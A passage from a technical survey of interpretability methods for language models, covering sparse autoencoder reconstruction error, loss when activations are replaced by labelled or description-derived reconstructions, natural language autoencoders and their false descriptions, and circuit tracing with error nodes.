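Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues predicted each token's squared error in a large dictionary by multiplying its squared error in a smaller one by a single constant. The predictions were good, though they got worse as the difference in size between the two dictionaries grew. A researcher could therefore use a small dictionary to predict which tokens a large one would reconstruct poorly, without training the large one.

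### What the two parts could consist of

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation vector is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. If the dictionary has learned the $m$ most common of the $n$ features, its error has three parts:

$$e = \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m}\left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i y_i}_{\text{features not yet learned}}$$

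Here $w_i$ and $y_i$ are a feature's true strength and direction, and $\hat{w}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the dictionary's estimates of them. The middle term, called introduced error, comes from small errors in the features the dictionary has learned.

They expect the linear error to consist mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error. To test this on vectors whose composition they knew, they treated a dictionary's output as a real activation and passed it through the dictionary again. They simulated unlearned features by switching off latents, the dense component by adding noise to the input, and introduced error by adding noise to the output. The dense component estimated from the split correlated with the input noise at 0.98, and the estimated introduced error correlated with the output noise at 0.90. Each estimate correlated with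 the other kind of noise at only 0.10 to 0.14.

This shows that the method works on vectors built from the dictionary's own latents. It failed on sums of random directions, because the estimated nonlinear part changed with the number of missing features when it should have stayed constant, even with no added noise. Interpreting the split therefore depends on real features being arranged much like the latents.

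There is direct evidence that dictionaries fail to learn some features. O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, yet its dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 percent of them. The part of the linear error that shrinks as the dictionary grows is consistent with unlearned features.

The error that would remain even with a very large dictionary needs a different explanation, and dense subspaces are a natural candidate. In a comment on *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, which reports preliminary results on Gemma 2 2B, a reader suggests that some variables occupy several dimensions but have small norm. A dictionary would need several latents to reconstruct such a variable and would gain little by doing so. Engels and colleagues propose adding a dense side channel to SAEs, which would capture a few dimensions without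 a sparsity limit.

Shrinkage, the tendency of some SAEs to make reconstructions too short, doesn't explain the linear error. The reconstructions of the Gemma dictionaries are about 10 percent shorter than the real vectors. If the regression only corrected for this, its prediction would be a small multiple of $x$, and its cosine similarity with $x$ would be close to 1. Engels and colleagues found about 0.5. A reconstruction that is 10 percent shorter than the original also needn't be biased. Its length would be the same if the error were perpendicular to it and made up 19 percent of the original's squared length.

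### Training on the error and putting it back

If the linear error contains more unlearned features than the nonlinear error, a new SAE should learn it more easily. Engels and colleagues tested this with a dictionary of 16,000 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose linear and nonlinear errors are about the same size. They trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error. The labels for its latents also scored about 5 percentage points higher.

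Both differences are in the expected direction, but small. The SAE for the linear part left more than half of the variance unexplained, which is a poor result if that part consists mainly of sparse features. The SAE for the nonlinear error explained 41 percent of it, so that part has some structure too. But introduced error would also have structure that an SAE could learn, because it is partly built from the dictionary's own directions.

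The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with its reconstruction, added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its share of the error, though the linear part may have restored slightly more.

This still doesn't show that the model stores information in the nonlinear part. Adding back error that the dictionary introduced repairs a distortion, which would help the model even if nothing were missing. The same reader makes this point about experiments in which restoring the errors restores a model's behaviour. The reader says the explanation would be "pretty boring" if only the nonlinear part were responsible, because restoring the error would only keep the reconstruction within the range of vectors the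 model normally produces. One of the researchers replied that restoring the errors also pushed the model towards a particular answer, as if the errors contained information about the prompt. The reader agreed that this made the boring explanation much weaker.

### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear part

Engels and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear error. In one, they replaced the usual encoder, which picks latents in one quick step, with gradient pursuit, which searches for a better combination of the same number of latents for each vector. This reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the nonlinear part is introduced error, most of it must come from something other than a bad choice of latents, such as slightly wrong directions or too few active latents.

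They also tried to predict the error from dictionaries at neighbouring sites, namely the previous layer's residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs that the model adds to it. These predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. The reconstruction at the same site predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular because they computed the nonlinear error from that reconstruction.

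Even a dictionary with no error at all could have the wrong latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, in which every activation is a multiple $a$ of one direction $v$. Pick another direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$, and give the dictionary the two directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

along with their opposites for negative values of $a$. Adding $d_+$ and $d_-$ in equal amounts cancels $u$ and leaves a multiple of $v$, so the reconstruction is exact for any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees. At 84 degrees, both latents are almost perpendicular to $v$, and each needs an activation of about $4.8a$. Removing one of them leaves an error nearly five times as long as the activation itself. Starting from a different $u$ gives another perfect dictionary whose directions are almost perpendicular to those of the first.

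### Whether errors do more harm than random changes

If reconstruction errors were like random noise, replacing an activation with its reconstruction would do about as much harm as a random change of the same size. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 Small with 2 million tokens. The measure was the KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities $p_t$ with the probabilities $q_t$ after the replacement:

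$$D = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

In the residual stream, replacing the original activation with the dictionary's reconstruction changed the model's predicted probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap. Rescaling the original vector to the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect, so shrinkage couldn't be the cause. The gap was still more than twofold when only one token's activation was replaced, so errors accumulating across the text weren't the cause either. The gap varied a lot between tokens, with many reconstructions no worse than a random change and others far worse. A token's frequency made no difference, but a token with a large gap in one layer tended to have a large gap in others.

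One reader thought this might be good news for SAEs. Suppose later layers depend on a limited set of feature directions and filter out interference below some threshold. A random change is spread thinly over all these directions, so its effect on each may fall below the threshold. An SAE that has learned the right directions makes its errors along them, so an error of the same length has a larger effect. Gurnee replied that if this were the full explanation, nearly every reconstruction should be much worse than a random change, and many were not.

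Gurnee had also suggested that the random baseline might be unfair. If activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model mostly ignores the rest, about half of a random change's squared length falls in the ignored dimensions. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so this alone would halve the KL divergence that a random change causes.

Two later studies looked for a better baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel moved each activation towards another vector, either a real activation or a random vector with the same average and correlations as real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that moving a tenth of the way towards another vector also removes a tenth of everything in the original activation. They instead used the difference between two other activations as the direction of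 the change. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a sum of features, some added and some subtracted.

Most of the gap disappears with this baseline. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that reconstructions do much more harm than uniformly random changes, but found that they do about as much harm as the changes used in the new baseline. The match was close at layer 6 for every L0 they tried, but it varied considerably between layers, so their results don't show that the gap vanishes throughout the model.

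According to this result, replacing an activation with its reconstruction still does damage, about as much as adding and removing a similar amount of real features at random. This fits the finding that restoring either part of the error improves predictions in proportion to that part's size.

An error's length is still a poor predictor of how much it changes the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve those predictions rather than the activation vector. These SAEs have large reconstruction errors but a low KL divergence. When the researchers lengthened the error vectors, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82.

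An activation also contains more than which latents are active and how strongly. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents. Matching the latents' statistics and geometry made the artificial activations more like real ones. But GPT-2's output hardly changes when a real activation moves a short distance, and the artificial ones had no such plateau around them. A dictionary could therefore list the right latents and still miss some relationship between them that the network depends on.

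### The error of dictionaries trained on one subject

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the linear and nonlinear split on their medical dictionaries. If general dictionaries leave out rare medical features for lack of space, a medical dictionary should have less linear error. As expected, a regression predicted less of the medical dictionaries' error than of the general dictionaries' error, and the size of the medical dictionaries' error was also harder to predict. The high L0 of the widest medical dictionaries could explain part of this, since the error vector becomes less predictable as L0 rises.

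The nonlinear FVU was higher for the medical dictionaries than for the general ones. O'Neill and colleagues describe what is left as a "smaller, more purely nonlinear residual", but only the total error can be smaller, not its nonlinear part. For example, suppose a general dictionary has an FVU of 35 percent (20 points linear and 15 nonlinear) and a medical one has an FVU of 20 percent (2 points linear and 18 nonlinear). The medical dictionary's total error is 15 points lower, but its nonlinear error is 3 points higher.

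They also conclude that domain-specific dictionaries of a reasonable size "can truly learn all required features" for their subject. Low linear error is weak evidence for this because it doesn't show that the latents match the network's features, and the larger nonlinear part of the error is still unexplained. The training and test text also overlap, which makes the label scores less reliable and could make the error look smaller than it would be on new medical text.

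This repetition used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of the layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely. It therefore shows how the split depends on the training text, but not whether the nonlinear part stays constant in newer models or in newer designs such as Matryoshka SAEs. Researchers could use the open Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3 to test whether it stays constant in newer models.

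## How well a language model predicts when only the explained part is kept

Reconstruction error measures the distance between the real and reconstructed activations. To find out how much that distance affects the model's predictions, researchers replace the real activations and check how well the model still predicts text. They can use the dictionary's whole reconstruction, keep only the latents that have labels, or discard the encoder and compute the latents' activations from the labels. Each test is harder than the one before, and a dictionary that does well with every latent may do no better than an empty layer when only its labels are left.

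### Putting in the whole reconstruction

Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model, with a reconstruction from their dictionary of 16 million latents. The reconstruction avoided 98.2 percent of the increase in loss caused by setting the residual stream to zero at that point. But the model then predicted only as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

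The compute figure comes from a lookup. If $L(C)$ is the loss of a model trained with compute $C$, one finds the smaller amount $C'$ that would give the same loss as the model with the dictionary in place:

$$L(C') = L_{\text{replaced}}, \qquad \text{compute equivalent} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

The two figures are compatible because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. If the original loss is 2.00 and the loss under zero ablation is 12.00, a score of 98.2 percent means a loss of 2.18. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct token is about 16 percent lower than it was originally. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute could easily have a loss of 2.18.

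The same lookup gives much lower scores for the invented dictionary from earlier. If the loss rises by 0.3 for each tenfold cut in compute, the labelled latents alone, with a loss of 3.9, correspond to a thousandth of the original compute. Activations computed from the labels, with a loss of 4.8, correspond to a millionth. Measured against zero ablation, the two scored 82 and 64 percent.

The test replaces activations at one site and leaves every layer before and after it unchanged. It also keeps every latent, whether or not anyone can say what it means, so the result doesn't show that the dictionary explains 10 percent of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues write that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, are not yet adequately monosemantic. Two models with the same loss can also make different mistakes. A model trained with less compute is probably a little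 worse almost everywhere, while a dictionary might raise the loss mostly on the tokens it reconstructs badly.

The result also depends on the reference model. Paulo and Belrose compared their dictionaries for Pythia 160M with saved checkpoints of the same model. Replacing one MLP layer with its transcoder gave the same loss as a checkpoint that had seen 25 percent of the training data, and inserting an SAE into the residual stream gave the same loss as a checkpoint at about 10 percent. These percentages are probably too high, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run usually has a higher loss than a model whose training schedule was planned for that amount of data. They are also rough, because the loss on the test texts did not fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next.

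Late in training, very small differences in loss correspond to large differences in data. In the comparison of transcoders and SAEs described earlier, a transcoder with a skip connection raised Pythia 160M's loss by 0.73 percent. If the transcoder here raised loss by a similar amount, an increase of less than 1 percent is equivalent to losing three-quarters of the training data.

### Keeping only the labelled latents

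To measure what the labelled latents contribute, a researcher would run the encoder as usual, keep the latents whose labels pass a stated test, set the rest to zero or to their averages, and decode. None of the studies discussed so far reports the resulting loss. They report loss with every latent in place, and they mostly report label scores for samples of a few hundred latents, but this measurement requires a score for every latent that fires.

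Cost doesn't seem to be the obstacle to measuring a labelled-only loss. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated that writing labels costs \$200 per million latents, so labelling a dictionary of 32,768 latents would cost about \$7, plus the cost of scoring. Paulo and Belrose already had most of what they needed. As a baseline for another experiment, they set a fraction of their transcoder's latents to zero. Choosing the latents with the worst labels would have given them a labelled-only loss.

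The closest measurement uses variance instead of loss. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small's activations for versions of the earlier prompt about Mary, John and the apple with other names, places and objects. The whole SAE explained 99.7 percent of the variance at the last token, but the fifteen latents that fired selectively for particular names explained only 31 percent.

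That 31 percent isn't the share of variance that has labels, since some of the other latents may have good labels, such as a place or an object. The 99.7 percent is unlikely to carry over to ordinary text. There are only 23,520 prompts of this form, made from 16 names, 7 places and 7 objects, so a dictionary has much less to represent than it would for text from the open internet.

Munigety also ran the reverse experiment, in which removing one of the name latents reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7 points, from an average lead of 3.73. With all fifteen removed, the model was still right on 98 percent of prompts, so it must have been able to get the name from something else. Keeping only the labelled latents tests whether they are sufficient for a behaviour, and removing them tests whether they are necessary. A dictionary could fail both tests if the same information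 is spread over many latents.

A labelled-only run could also discard the wrong latents. Among the name latents, the more selective ones tended to have less effect on the output, with a correlation of −0.56. If that correlation was computed from only the fifteen latents, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.07, so the relationship may be weak. Even so, a researcher who kept the most selective latents could not be sure of keeping the ones that affect the output most.

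### Computing activations from token patterns

Gao and colleagues computed activations from descriptions, using the token patterns they had generated for GPT-2 small. To build a pattern, they took up to 16 places where a latent fired and found the shortest stretch of text ending there that still activated it at least half as strongly. They then replaced any position that didn't matter to the activation with a wildcard. A program can match these patterns against a text without using a language model.

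When a pattern matches, it gives a predicted activation $s$. Gao and colleagues multiply this by a constant for each latent, chosen to fit the true activation $a$ as closely as possible:

$$\text{scale} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

Suppose a pattern matches four tokens and predicts 1 on each, and the true activations are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The scale is 1, so the latent contributes 1 on all four tokens, which is half the correct amount on the first two and too much on the last two. Without the two false matches, the scale would be 2 and the prediction would be exact. An imprecise pattern therefore weakens the latent even on tokens where the pattern is right.

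They decoded the predicted activations and inserted the result into the residual stream at layer 8 of 12. They report that this explains more of GPT-2 small than explaining bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) would, and that larger and sparser dictionaries gave a lower loss. Bigrams are a weak baseline, since a model that knows only bigrams predicts each token from the one before it. Still, the later layers received only what the patterns supplied, so the patterns must have carried some information beyond the current word.

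### Computing activations from written labels

Labels in ordinary language can describe things that token patterns can't, such as a topic or a tone, but then a language model has to apply them. In the experiment by Paulo and Belrose, introduced earlier, the transcoder has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token. They replaced its encoder as follows:

1. Llama 3 8B read a text along with one latent's label and rated how strongly the latent should fire on the last token. Paulo and Belrose took the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If it gave 70 percent to 0, 20 percent to 1 and 10 percent to 5, the rating was 0.7.
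2. They repeated this for every latent on 10,000 texts.
3. They converted the ratings by **quantile normalisation**, which replaces each rating with the true activation of the same rank. If a latent really fires on 0.1 percent of tokens, only the highest 0.1 percent of its ratings stay above zero.
4. They kept the 32 largest activations on each token, decoded them and measured the model's loss.

The normalisation in step 3 is needed because the weighted average is almost never exactly zero. Even a latent that has nothing to do with the text gets a small positive rating, and thousands of small ratings add up. Without the normalisation, the loss was about as high as that of a model that had barely begun training.

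With all the activations computed from labels, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15 percent of the data. Setting the layer's output to zero gave a similar loss. The transcoder with its real activations only matched a checkpoint trained on 25 percent of the data, so even perfect labels could not have done better. The labels recovered almost none of the small gap between zeroing the layer and using the real activations.

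Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing only some of the latents, in varying fractions, with predictions from their labels and computing the rest with the real encoder, but the result was no better. The predictions did only slightly better than setting the replaced latents to zero when those latents had the best detection scores, and worse than zero when they were chosen at random. So a typical label in this dictionary was less useful to the model than predicting that the latent never fires. Zero isn't the strictest baseline either, because setting a latent to the best constant, in Li and Janson's sense, harms the model's predictions less.

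The similar results for the residual-stream SAE, mentioned earlier, rest on only 1,000 texts.

#### The choice of target distribution

The normalisation depends on how often and how strongly each latent fires. Paulo and Belrose first measured this on 10 million tokens of other text. When they measured it on the same texts being predicted, the results improved significantly, and using the labels worked better than zeroing the layer.

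This version uses information that the labels don't contain. If a latent doesn't fire on any of the 10,000 texts, its target distribution is all zeros, and the normalisation removes every false alarm for it. Part of the improvement therefore comes from knowing how the true activations are distributed. Paulo and Belrose expect that with 100,000 texts the two distributions would become more alike and the labels would beat zero ablation without this extra information. That would take about 3.3 billion predictions, which they couldn't afford, and they still conclude that they could not outperform zero ablation.

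Sample size matters because an average latent fires on only about 10 of the 10,000 texts. It would fire on about one text in a sample of 1,000, and the match between predicted and true distributions was much worse in a test with that smaller sample.

### How specific a label has to be

Paulo and Belrose mainly blame the false alarms described earlier. If a dictionary has $D$ latents, $k$ of them active, the expected number of false alarms on a token is

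$$(D - k)\,(1 - \text{specificity})$$

For the transcoder, the labels would need extremely high specificity before most of the predicted activations were right. The last column shows the case where the labels catch all 32 active latents.

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of predicted latents that are really active |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (about what they measured) | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
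| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

Quantile normalisation doesn't solve this problem, because it can remove most of a label's correct predictions along with its false alarms. For example, a latent might fire on 10 of 10,000 texts, and its label might catch all 10 with 99 percent specificity. The label would also produce about 100 false alarms. Normalisation keeps the 10 highest ratings out of these 110. If real and false activations get similar ratings, only about one of the 10 kept will be real, and about nine correct predictions will be lost.

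The usual tests of labels use too few passages to show whether a label is specific enough. Paulo and Belrose scored labels by detection on 100 passages where the latent fired and 100 where it was silent. A label with 97 percent specificity would get all 100 silent passages right about one time in 20. If every label in the dictionary had 97 percent specificity, there would be around 980 false alarms per token. To be reasonably sure that a label's specificity is above 99.9 percent, a test would need about 3,000 silent passages with no mistakes.

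Larger dictionaries need even more specific labels. With 16 million latents and 32 active, specificity would have to reach about 99.9998 percent for half of the predicted activations to be real. Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that larger dictionaries did better with token patterns. One possible reason is that a pattern such as "don't stop" automatically rules out nearly all text, whereas a language model applying a label could be wrong on any token.

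Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents so that it has to describe how they differ. This would help more with false alarms caused by vague labels than with those caused by the model misapplying labels, but their experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

### Natural language autoencoders

The specificity problem arises because each latent has one fixed label, and every label must be checked against every token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by not using a dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a new description for each activation vector and then rebuilds the vector from the description.

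An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in the place where a word's embedding would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the vector came from, reads the paragraphs, and a learned linear map plus an offset turns its final activation into an estimate of the original vector. Training minimises

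$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, rescaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's description and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor recovers the vector more closely.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and when the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text, and afterwards penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. Training on the summaries alone brought the share of variance explained (1 minus FVU) to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 on three Claude models.

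The NLA's FVU of 20 to 40 percent is in the range that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-4 dictionaries, although the models and layers differ. An NLA has no unlabelled latents, because all the information it keeps passes through text. The reconstruction from that text captures 60 to 80 percent of the activation's variance, but the prediction loss can't be calculated from this share, for the same reasons as with dictionaries. The NLA also discards the vector's length and covers only one layer. It generates about 500 tokens per activation, so it is too slow to run on every token of a long text.

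The researchers tested whether the two models were communicating in a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its paragraphs or translating it into French lowered the variance explained only slightly. The information is therefore mostly in the text's meaning, so it is natural to assume that the text is true.

### False descriptions that rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the text in NLA descriptions, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

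Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each NLA description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. However, a different model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. The descriptions contain a lot of information about the text, even though the text doesn't support most of their claims.

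Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with variance explained, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. This seems to conflict with the flat rate of false claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, but the index also counts writing defects, and the two studies used different models and judges.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that reconstruction doesn't depend on whether the explanations are true. It describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B whose training began with summaries that Claude was told to write so that every statement was false. This NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, and 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible given the text. In the normally trained NLA, the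 share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning.

Part of the explanation may be that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make things up. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the summaries, which is about the last word, reached 0.67. Most of the variance these NLAs explain could therefore come from a correct statement about a single word, with the other paragraphs adding little. The false claims might also help if they differ from text to text in ways the reconstructor can learn.

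The comparison with larger models is somewhat reassuring. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 percent of the claims Anthropic's NLA made about themes on Claude Opus 4.6 were plausible, along with 28 percent of its claims about named entities and 24 percent about details. This NLA made far more true claims than the smaller model's NLA, even though its reconstruction was worse, with only 0.61 of the variance explained.

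Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true claim. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down, each of length 1. The description "horizontal" rules out half of them. If the reconstructor then guesses "right", its squared error is either 0 or 4, with an average of 2. Without a description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for the true and useful word "horizontal". Their alternative trains the reconstructor to remove noise added to the activation, a task where ruling out the vertical directions helps. This kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of false claims.

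In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general objection that successful reconstruction shows only that a description has enough information to pick out an activation, not that the description is correct. Similarly, a library shelf mark leads a reader to exactly one book but contains nothing about its plot.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence that the descriptions do more than this. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it produced the new rhyme. Šekrst and Geld suggest that in a similar edit, the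 added vector simply passes on the new wording, much as a prompt would. If so, the experiment confirms that the reconstructor can encode the idea of a mouse in an activation, but it is weaker evidence that the verbalizer had correctly described a plan.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well a natural language autoencoder (NLA) separates true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor rebuilt a vector from each candidate description, and the test selected the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. It selected the NLA's own description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the NLA's description by a single false claim, it selected the NLA's description only 60.2 percent of the time, which is not clearly different from chance given 35 cases and a standard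 error of 6.7 points.

The test treats the NLA's own description as the true one, although most claims in such descriptions may be false. A rival with one more false claim is then only slightly worse than the original, and for that reason alone a reconstructor could fail to do better with the original. A stricter version would start from descriptions that people had checked against the text. Deleting every false claim and measuring how much variance the remaining text explains would also help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote descriptions to remove contradictory claims, and the variance explained dropped substantially. Contradictory claims can't all be true, so some of the reconstruction relied on false statements.

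## How much of a traced circuit passes through error terms

Prediction loss measures how much a replacement harms a model across many texts, but it does not show how the model arrives at a particular answer. To find that out, researchers trace a circuit, meaning the latents that drive one behaviour and the connections between them. Part of every circuit passes through the reconstruction error, which researchers represent with error nodes. Like latents, these nodes influence later layers, but they have no labels.

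### Tracing a circuit with error nodes

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each latent is a node in the circuit, as is the whole reconstruction error at each site. Without the error nodes, the latents would pass a slightly different vector to the next layer, and the circuit would describe a different network. The errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

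To find the nodes that matter, the researchers compare two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is how much $m$ changes when the model reads the first input but the node has the value $a_{\text{patch}}$ that it would have on the second:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}) \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

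Running the model once for every node would take too long, so they estimate each effect with the gradient on the right. If $m$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of a latent, and the latent goes from 0 to 3, the estimated effect is 1.5. A single gradient underestimates the effects of some nodes in the earliest layers, so they combine gradients from ten points between the two values. The circuit includes every node, latent or error term, whose effect exceeds a threshold.

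**Faithfulness** measures how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ reproduces on its own:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average metric when every node outside the circuit is held at its mean, $M$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, with every node at its mean. Suppose the metric measures how strongly the model favours the right verb, and averages 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the traced circuit. The traced circuit's faithfulness is $(2.5 - 0.5) / (3.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$.

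Marks and colleagues tested four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to ones where a phrase or clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". On average, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They measured this from layer 2 upwards because the earliest layers mostly handle specific words that may not recur in the test sentences.

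The comparison favours the latents because one error node stands for an entire vector, which has 512 entries in this model. The researchers therefore also tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit reached. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which estimates the nodes' effects with relevance patching instead, found the same pattern.

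A likely reason is that each layer passes everything on through the residual stream. If five successive dictionaries each kept 90 percent of the relevant signal, and nothing restored the rest, only 59 percent would remain after the fifth. Removing an MLP error takes away only part of what one layer adds to the stream.

The circuit that people interpret is also much smaller than the one that performs well. For sentences with a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes were left to annotate. These nodes form a plausible algorithm. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the clause's boundaries, and others promote the matching verb form. The faithfulness of this circuit is 0.21, so about four fifths of the model's performance depends on nodes outside it.

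An incomplete circuit can still be useful. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They examined the 67 latents in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and switched those off. On a balanced test set, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, while its accuracy on gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to guessing. If much of the information about gender had reached the classifier through the errors, switching off latents wouldn't have removed it.

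### What is left when the circuit is removed

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without containing everything that drives it. To measure **circuit completeness**, Marks and colleagues remove the circuit's nodes from the full model and compute the faithfulness of the rest, $M \setminus C$, which should be near 0 if the circuit is complete. In the invented example, if the model without the circuit still favours the right verb by 0.75, the score is $0.25/2.5$, or 0.1.

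Removing only a few nodes from their latent circuits eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node left in place. The errors therefore couldn't produce the right verb without those latents. Eliminating performance by removing neurons took hundreds of them. But a circuit can score 0 and still be missing nodes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three ways two nodes, A and B, can combine. The table gives the scores of a circuit that contains A but misses B.

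| How A and B combine | Faithfulness of the circuit (ideal 1) | Faithfulness of the rest (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary (AND) | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough (OR) | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds half (ADDER) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The circuit misses B in both rows, but it gets a perfect score on one test in the first row and on the other test in the second. Tracing can also overlook both nodes in the OR case, because changing one of them has no effect while the other still works. The paper therefore combines noising, which damages a node in a run that works, with denoising, which restores a node in a run that doesn't. Restoring either node in the OR case brings the behaviour back.

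A stricter formula comes from Kevin Wang and others, as the post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* sets out. If $F$ is a circuit's performance, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. With nothing in $K$, this compares the circuit with the full model. With the whole circuit in $K$, it compares the rest of the model with an empty circuit. It therefore catches the missing node in all three rows. However, a circuit of 86 nodes has about $8 \times 10^{25}$ subsets, so researchers can only test a few.

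The choice of ablation affects all these scores, as it does loss recovered. In the post's example, part of the circuit has the same nonzero value on every prompt. Setting that part to zero can make a circuit without it score very badly, while replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing.

### The replacement model and the attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces circuits one prompt at a time, using cross-layer transcoders. It first builds a replacement model, in which the transcoder's output replaces every MLP output while attention runs as usual. This model has no error nodes, so an inaccuracy in one layer distorts the input to the next.

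The researchers' largest dictionary for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents. With it, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. To leave out trivial predictions, the researchers kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident. The two models would probably agree more often on unfiltered text.

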